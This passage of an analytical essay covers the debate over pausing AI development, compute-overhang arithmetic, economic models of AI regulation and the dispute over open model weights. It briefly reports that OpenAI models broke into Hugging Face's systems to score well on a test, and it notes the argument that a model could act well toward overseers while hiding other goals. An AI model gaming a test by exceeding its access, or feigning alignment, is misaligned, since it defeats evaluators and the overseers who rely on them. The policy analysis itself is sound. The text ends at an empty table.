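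Campaigners also had few proposals for enforcing a pause at first. Two years later, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, including Meindertsma, published a detailed one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They described a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to the necessary computing power. Their plan covers how to stop development but leaves open how much safety research could achieve during a pause.

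### Safety research without stronger models

Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, made the most detailed case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She argued that a pause would damage research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Researchers make progress by watching a system misbehave, correcting it and watching again. A pause would confine them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to test and worked mostly on theory. In her view, much of that theory turned out to be useless or misleading.

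Belrose was also optimistic about the methods of the time. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She argued that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings.

Several commenters replied that a model could earn the same ratings by behaving well towards people who have power over it while keeping different goals, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its aims. The participants did not resolve this. Alexander had also asked a handful of researchers whether they needed stronger models, and they told him they still had plenty to do with GPT-4.

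Later events give some support to both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to score well on a test, which showed that training had not eliminated such behaviour. But GPT-4 was much too weak to do anything like this, so researchers limited to it could not have studied the problem directly. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause, since researchers still had plenty to learn from GPT-4, but much stronger against a ten-year pause.

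### Developers who would not stop

A pause in only some countries could also put less careful developers in the lead. Belrose expected that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, and other governments would increase their investment while they had the chance. The same problem arises between companies if the pause is voluntary, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to take part.

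Manheim called this a straw man. In the comments on Belrose's essay, he wrote that he was proposing an international agreement, with national rules as a step towards it, and not a temporary halt in a few countries. Belrose answered that calling a national pause a first step does not ensure that an international agreement follows. If campaigners persuade one government but not the rest, they get the policy that Manheim considered a mistake. She was right to insist on judging the pause that governments would probably adopt. Alexander sensibly suggested reducing this risk by negotiating a treaty and signing it only once enough other countries had agreed, though rivals might still break it.

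The two sides also drew different lessons from history. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. CFCs were widely used commercially, but manufacturers could switch to a more expensive substitute, whereas a company that wants a stronger AI model has no obvious alternative. Manheim also cited nuclear weapons treaties, which limited the weapons' spread and number without abolishing them. After the debate, he wrote that Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought.

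### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI was more worried about a pause that succeeded. He thought governments might find it hard to end, as with the ban on nuclear tests above ground, which began as a temporary measure. Regulators can also become so strict that an industry stops growing, as happened with American nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its older reactors for what was meant to be three months and never restarted them. But biologists who suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules.

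Those biologists could say what a safe experiment looked like. No company in 2023 could have proved that a frontier model was safe. If a law had required such proof before a pause could end, the pause might well have lasted for decades. A fixed end date avoids this but may arrive before anyone is ready. The condition for ending a pause therefore matters at least as much as its planned length.

Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse suddenly or require more and more coercion, because training gets cheaper every year and a ban would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Belrose feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce such a pause could become a permanent tyranny. Manheim replied that the world had contained nuclear weapons fairly well without a global dictatorship. That comparison would be much less reassuring if frontier training no longer needed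 large, visible data centres.

Alexander doubted that a pause could last forever. He experimented with an online forecasting model that predicted transformative AI in about 2040, and even drastic limits on computing power delayed the predicted date to no later than 2070. He was still somewhat worried about a permanent pause, because he put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but the chance of disaster or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. Someone who accepts those numbers can still support a short pause, but has good reason to fear a permanent one. Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone, so he had little reason to object to a permanent pause.

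### How large a compute overhang would be

A pause stops companies from training bigger models, but they may still buy chips, and manufacturers may still improve them. The computing power that builds up in the meantime is called a compute overhang. When the pause ends, companies could jump straight to models they would otherwise have reached in several steps. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps, because people would have no time to find and correct mistakes.

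Let C be the computation in the largest training run when the pause begins, and suppose it normally grows by a factor g each year. After T years without a pause, it would be C·g^T. With a pause, the largest run stays at C, but the computing power available for the next one grows at a share f of the normal rate. The share applies to the exponent, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth. When the pause ends, companies can immediately train a model with C·g^(fT). They are still behind by a factor of g^T/g^(fT), or g^(T(1−f)), which normal growth takes T(1−f) years to cover. So if growth then returns to normal:

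net delay = T(1 − f)

The table gives the results for a pause of one year and fourfold yearly growth.

| Share of growth that continues (f) | Largest run just after the pause | Largest run without a pause | Net delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4C | 4C | None |
| 0.5 | 2C | 4C | 6 months |
| 0 | C | 4C | 12 months |

Even with f = 1, no model arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. A run of size 2C, which would have been possible after six months, has to wait for twelve. But runs of 2C and 4C become possible on the same day, so nobody gets six months to study the smaller model first. A six-month pause causes at most a twofold jump. Belrose herself argued that extra computation brings sharply diminishing returns, which makes such a jump seem less worrying.

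In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that AI development would partly catch up after a pause, though he did not know how far. Full catch-up is unlikely because companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and because better models bring in revenue and talent.

Other figures allow a rough estimate of f. Belrose wrote that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in ten years but only 1.3-fold in one, and the one-year growth corresponds to an f of 0.2 and a net delay of almost ten months. If companies also keep buying chips, f is higher. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's total computing power at about 2.2 times a year. If that continued through the pause, and the company used the same fraction of it for its largest run, f would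 be about 0.57 and the net delay about five months. The delay could be shorter for a company that saved up for one enormous run, and would be longer for one whose investors lost interest.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a later essay, argues that critics of a pause are ranking a side effect above the direct effect, and so need a strong argument. A commenter tried to supply one, estimating that three new generations of chips during a three-year pause could make each dollar buy 64 times as much computing. He extrapolated from the gain between two generations of one product. Belrose's longer-run figure gives only a 2.3-fold improvement over three years.

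There is little historical evidence either way. Jeffrey Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. The closest match he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it while engines kept improving, and a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Rapid progress followed, but it fell just short of the earlier trend and did not last. Readers suggested the American navy after the treaty limits of the 1920s and 1930s as another example, but Heninger found the data too unreliable to use. He concluded that ["overhang is uncommon"]. Pauses are also uncommon, so his finding is only weak evidence against the worry.

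Stein-Perlman suggested ending a pause with a ceiling that rises gradually. After a one-year pause with f = 1, for example, a ceiling that rose sixteenfold a year would bring companies back to the normal path after one more year. This would avoid the overnight jump, though progress would run at twice its normal speed during that year. It also requires governments to keep to the schedule, and a court ruling or alarm about a foreign rival could end the limit all at once.

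The formula doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. If these halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, the twelve-month delay at f = 0 shrinks to eight months, because part of the usual progress continues during the pause. One commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* guessed that a strictly enforced limit on computation would make progress two to four times slower but not stop it. Yudkowsky proposed lowering the ceiling on computation over time to offset such improvements.

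The formula also leaves out safety work. With f = 1 the net delay is zero, but researchers still get an extra year with the existing models before anything stronger appears, and they lose the chance to study the models in between. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether researchers learn mainly from new models, as Belrose believes, or had years of work left on GPT-4.

### What companies did instead

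No pause took place. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. The commitments set no limit on training and carried no penalties of their own. The letter may have helped bring them about, but its influence is hard to judge because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn governments' attention to AI.

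Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. In these policies, each company names dangerous abilities in advance and the safeguards they require. If a model develops one of these abilities before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to stop until they are. This is close to the surgical pause, except that each company decides for itself when it must stop and can rewrite the policy later.

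In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get such policies adopted, and that people kept asking him whether he favoured a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

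## 2023–2024: economic models of speed and regulation

In the second half of 2023, while campaigners argued about a pause, economists circulated three papers with mathematical models of parts of the argument. The papers cover how fast businesses should adopt AI, when a developer should release a new system, and how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. None of the models exactly represents a halt to training, so applying them to a pause takes some care.

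### Adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused. Some sectors then can't switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

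Let μ be the believed probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so each year without a disaster is mildly good news:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Starting from 20%, with λ at 5% a year, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. If both technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should switch once

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

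Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the sector's output from the new and the old technology, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The damage after a disaster is d times the new technology's output, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly loss into its present value.

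In their illustration, ρ is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half the sectors using the new technology would get stuck, and d ranges from 1 to 5. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The table applies the rule to three sectors.

| Damage as a multiple of output (d) | Years until the switch, 2.6% growth | Years until the switch, 3.8% growth |
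| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 5 | 43 | 59 |

With faster growth, the safest sector adopts the technology sooner and the dangerous ones adopt it later. The potential damage grows along with the technology. ρ − gₙ also falls from 1.4% to 0.2%, so permanent damage counts seven times as much, while a few years' delay matters little to someone who values the distant future so highly.

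This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, the most dangerous sector switches under the same rule after 31 years with slow growth and after 24 with fast growth, so the paradox disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves show that it also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is still best in that case, but the best pace is faster when growth is faster.

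Private firms switch too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. If that part is p, a yearly tax on each sector corrects the mistake:

tax = μλη(d − p)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)

To set this tax, the government needs to know d and p for every sector. A uniform tax requires less information, but it can delay adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Because it would bear little of the damage itself, it would be among the first to adopt under any uniform tax, although it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a limit by sector, which can correct the order by letting sectors with low social damage choose freely when to adopt and barring the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no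 regulation if firms ignore part of the damage, and combining it with a uniform tax does better still.

The model supports both delaying adoption and using a market tool, since the tax works by causing delay. It gives much less support to a pause in training, because it assumes that the technology keeps improving while the sectors wait and that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If they learned mainly by studying stronger models, as Belrose argued in the debate over a pause, they would learn less by waiting. The model also assumes that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on adoption. Slower adoption leaves fewer sectors stuck with the technology, but it can't prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

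In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from the passage of time and from scaling the technology up. Their regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's, and the technology can't be scaled back. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator updates in light of new evidence. It is the only robust policy that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. This policy is close to pacing, and a pause is the special case in which the cap stays where it is. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the technology can't be scaled back, because going slowly is valuable mainly when a mistake can't be undone.

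### Testing combined with liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a single developer that chooses how novel to make a system and whether to test it on a few users before selling it to everyone. Novel systems are more useful, but their side effects are harder to predict. The developer suffers from these effects as much as any other person does, but ignores their effects on other people.

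Let B be the total benefit of the system, which the developer collects through its price, and H the harm to each person. With N households and one developer, society should release the system only if (N + 1)H ≤ B, but the developer will release it whenever H ≤ B. In a society of 99 households, the developer would accept up to 100 times as much harm per person as society should.

A regulator that approves only the systems that pass society's test would block the bad releases, but the developer decides how novel to make its system before the regulator reviews it. Because the developer bears only a small share of the harm from approved systems, it still aims for more novelty than society wants. Compulsory testing without liability also fails, because the developer can discover the harm and sell the system anyway.

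Full liability solves both problems in this model, but only if the developer can pay the damages it owes. Guerreiro and colleagues model a limited ability to pay by capping the developer's payment at its revenue.

If a system would earn $100 million but has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million, so nobody should release it untested. The table leaves out the developer's own small share of the harm.

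| Rule | Expected payment for an untested release | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | Nothing | Releases at once |
| Full liability | $200 million | Tests first |
| Liability up to revenue | $10 million | Releases at once |
| Liability up to revenue, with compulsory testing | Untested release forbidden | Tests, then sells only if the system is harmless |

The combination works because the test shows the developer how much harm the system will do before it is released. Once the developer knows that the harm will be $2 billion, losing its $100 million of revenue is enough to deter it from releasing the system. The remaining drawback is that some systems safe enough for immediate release have to wait. Guerreiro and colleagues think this drawback is small, because a trial usually takes up a small part of a product's life.

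This is probably the best theoretical case that ordinary tools can make AI safe, but it assumes that a trial on a tiny group reveals the harm perfectly and does almost no damage itself. Suppose instead that the test leaves a 1% chance of $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is again $200 million, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million, so it releases the system. Tests of frontier models usually leave this kind of uncertainty. The trial itself may also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

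In March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) circulated a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* with a different main conclusion. They now assumed that developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and that the regulator can't observe what developers believe. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10% expects to pay only $20 million even under full liability, so it releases the system untested.

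A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, avoids part of this problem. But optimistic developers would still run trials on too many people, and if the tax depended on their stated beliefs, they would exaggerate their worries to pay less. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the May revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend that the regulator limit the size of the trial and then decide on wider release from the results. In this version, a trial leaves some uncertainty, and liability capped at revenue no longer produces the right decision even after the trial.

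Approval performs best here partly because of two assumptions. First, the main model starts with a finished system, so the earlier objection that developers would aim for too much novelty doesn't apply. Second, welfare is measured by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developers were right about the risk and the regulator too fearful, approval would keep useful systems off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the danger.

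The revision mentions work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn about harm by using the technology. This learning is a reason to spread the technology faster if adoption can be undone. If a release can't be undone, as when a model's weights are published, Guerreiro and colleagues would allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

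Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. After T years of use, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. Society should go on until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10.

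How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With starting consumption set at 1 and ū a constant chosen so that v starts at 6:

- for γ = 1, v(c) = ū + log c, with ū = 6
- for γ > 1, v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), which gives ū = 7 for γ = 2

For γ = 2, solving 7c − 1 = 10 gives c = 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption gets there in 4.5 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%. Jones's results for the three values of γ are:

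| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Accepted risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2 or more, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so the risk soon stops being worth taking. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, and society should stop at once whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

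In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, while longer lives raise it enormously, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That risk is too high if AI brings only growth, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. The case for taking the risk therefore depends on the medical benefits, and on safer systems being unable to provide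 most of them.

A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more future people enjoy the longer lives. Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree.

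Jones acknowledges that his model also leaves out the option that campaigners for a pause care about most, waiting while the risk comes down. On his figures, halving a death rate of 1% saves 0.5% of the population each year. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly half a percentage point. Whether a year of safety research would achieve that is an empirical question outside the model. Houlden added a pause for safety work to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

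Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If s is the share of national income spent on this, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of national income. His full model gives 15.8% with its baseline assumptions and an average of more than 8% over many random combinations of assumptions, without counting future generations. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. Spending nothing is best only when the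 risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The result is a good argument for taxes or public funding far beyond anything governments have tried, but not for a pause in particular, since giving up output is only one way to pay for lower risk.

### Rival developers and the cost of slowing down

The three 2023 models leave out competition between developers, which is the focus of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In this paper's model, two companies each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

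If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which a company in the lead stops and waits for safety research because it has too much to lose. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do. So companies might slow down without being forced to, but only to protect their own profits. The risk of a disaster that hurt mainly bystanders would restrain them much less.

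Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about what companies have built internally. Disclosure rules are usually proposed as part of ordinary regulation, but in this model they also make a voluntary slowdown easier to maintain.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for more safety research should come from. He distinguishes the danger of each move to a stronger model from the danger of operating a model over time. Slowing down does not reduce the first danger and prolongs exposure to the second, so it helps only if safety knowledge improves enough in the meantime.

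In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. That favours moving computing power to safety research over slowing down, at least when customers give up only a modest share of services. If they give up much more, they have so little computing power left that slowing capability research becomes the way to gain more safety with less further loss of services. These percentages come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

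A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines proposals to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, for example at 1%, while also promising that development won't fall too far behind. Without progress in safety, the risk from the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If it fell short, the government would have to either allow more risk than it promised or let development fall too far behind.

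## 2023–2024: the first dispute over open weights

Developers faced decisions about irreversible releases well before economists modelled them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish its 1.5 billion weights. AI researchers normally shared their models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the likely misuses. The company instead published a version about a twelfth of the size, calling its decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

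OpenAI then released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. The delays gave the company and four research partners time to study the risks before the public had the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, studied how easily people fall for computer-written disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had also watched online forums and found some talk of misuse, but no direct misuse. They attributed the talk to the early publicity and acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

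Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought it had handled the release badly by hinting at dangers without enough support. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could.

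We can't tell from the lack of visible misuse whether the delay worked. People may have used the time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous. A staged release is useful only until someone leaks or copies the version still held back. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022, first offering its text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Users easily got around the filters against sexual images, and fake pornography of real people spread online.

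### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week somebody leaked the weights on the message board 4chan. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* that supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build better safeguards, while critics feared that criminals would alter the model. Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

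In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, asking how the company had assessed the risk. They complained that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*). Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI just as Congress was turning to regulation.

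The next month Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling the model open source. The bigger problem for safety is that such terms restrain large companies but not anonymous criminals.

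Renting the computing time to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Anyone who downloaded them got the trained models for free, which is why both sides thought the release mattered.

### The case for keeping some weights closed

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected that some models in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. Their main worry was harm on a scale that other researchers had put at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They did not ask for a ban on all open models. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that existing models had arguably not reached the most dangerous level.

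Supporters of open models often point to ordinary software, where publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers. Many people look for flaws, and the developer can fix most of them with a small update. Seger and colleagues thought this would be less true of highly capable models. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes a lot of time and computing power, and there may be no simple fix. Even if there is one, an attacker has good reason to keep using the old version. Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers had used two open models to develop attacks that worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

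Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. It can also add dangerous abilities, though this is harder because the attacker needs suitable data and more skill. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to assess both the version they planned to publish and what other people could turn it into.

Keeping weights closed may only delay the spread of an ability. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. If costs kept falling at that rate, a $100 million model would cost $10 million after a little over two years and $1 million after four and a half. The delay is worth having if people use it to strengthen their defences, as Seger and colleagues hoped, but it is worth much less if nobody does or if another developer publishes a similar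 model a few months later.

They also thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release, deeper access for approved researchers and auditors, and a public say in how companies govern their models. They suggested liability, licences and fines to enforce safety measures. In this proposal, these ordinary regulatory tools are a way to restrict open weights rather than an alternative to restricting them.

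### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) assessed open models more favourably. Its 25 co-authors included people at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, though they wrote in their own names.

One benefit of open weights was outside research. Researchers who simulate human behaviour may need a model that can produce toxic speech, which most closed services suppress. Companies also retire closed models regularly, so other scientists can't repeat earlier experiments on them. But researchers often need more than the weights. They need the training data too, for instance, to find out whether a model amplifies its biases.

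Open models can also increase competition among businesses that build products on them. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Publishers of open models are at a disadvantage because they generally don't see the conversations and feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

A business that runs an open model keeps its data private and can also decide what the model should refuse to do. With a closed model, the developer makes that decision for everyone.

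Variety among AI products may also make society less fragile. The Meltdown and Spectre security flaws were so serious because a vast number of computers relied on Intel and ARM processors. Similarly, if many applications are built on one AI model, a flaw in it could make them all fail together. Open models are easier to customise, so products based on them may differ more.

The alternatives that Seger and colleagues proposed could probably provide much of the research benefit of open weights, if companies had to give access to critics as well as supporters. They would do less for privacy and independence from the developer, because the developer would still run the model and could change the terms of access. The dispute is therefore hardest to settle for people whose main fear is concentrated power.

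### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement came from people comparing open models with different things, or with nothing. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, measured against existing technology and closed models. The analysis has six steps, which fraudulent emails can illustrate:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it might be a small gang that writes personalised emails to steal bank passwords.
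2. Establish how much of this fraud already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, the banks' own checks and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk. If it writes convincing emails but filters catch them as often as those written by people, it may add little.
5. Consider how defences could improve in response, perhaps with the help of the same models.
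6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve.

They then applied these steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. The table lists some of the main gaps in the others.

| Misuse | What the study contributed | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised scam emails | Unskilled criminals could leave the writing to a model | Whether the emails would get past existing protections |
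| Malicious software | Examples of defences, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Evidence that open models had contributed to real attacks |
| Disinformation | Models make false content cheaper to write | The cost of spreading it, and whether it persuades anyone |
| Pandemic viruses | A clear threat from people without training | A comparison with what is already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Ways to limit or delay a release | A thorough comparison with closed models |
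| Faked intimate images | Open models drove the growth of services that make them | A comparison with closed models and older software |
| Child sexual abuse material | Most computer-made examples came from Stable Diffusion models | Nothing |

The relevant part of the paper by Seger and colleagues was its study of malicious software. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a gap in a study did not make it wrong, but meant that the study alone could not show that open models increase the danger. On biological weapons, they cited two experiments in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed. Those experiments tested the models of the time, and the evidence from later models is more worrying.

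They analysed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 some faulty code, both identified the flaw, so closing the weights would not have kept this ability from attackers. This conclusion depended on an explicit assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

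The marginal risk was considerable for faked intimate images. People could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then use the fine-tuned model without any expertise. But many of these models already ran on a laptop or a phone, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. Restricting new releases would therefore achieve little in the area where the evidence of harm was strongest. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

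That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait for proof of harm before restricting weights, because the proof usually comes after the release. But a developer that had to prove a model would never add to any risk couldn't publish anything. The framework doesn't settle who should have to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues also said that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and they left out the possibility of AI systems taking over.

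### The choice of baseline

Suppose that 1,000 attempts at an attack lead to 2.0 successes without AI, 2.3 with closed models and 2.6 with a new open model. AI adds 0.6 successes in total, but the open release adds only 0.3, because attackers could already get the other 0.3 from closed models. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, also mentions both closed models and earlier technologies as possible baselines. The right figure for deciding whether to allow this release is 0.3, because the closed models would still be available if it were blocked.

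But it is right only while the closed models stay as they are. If their developers improve the safeguards and bring the rate back to 2.0, the open model will account for the whole 0.6, and nobody can withdraw that model. The success rate also doesn't reflect changes in the number of attempts. If attackers try 1,500 times instead of 1,000 because nobody monitors the open model, there will be 3.9 successes instead of 2.3, an increase of 1.6.

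A further objection is that small steps add up. If ten open models come out one after another, each adding 0.3, a regulator who compares each model only with the one before would find an increase of 0.3 each time and miss the total increase of 3.

| Open release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added since the last release | Added since before the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
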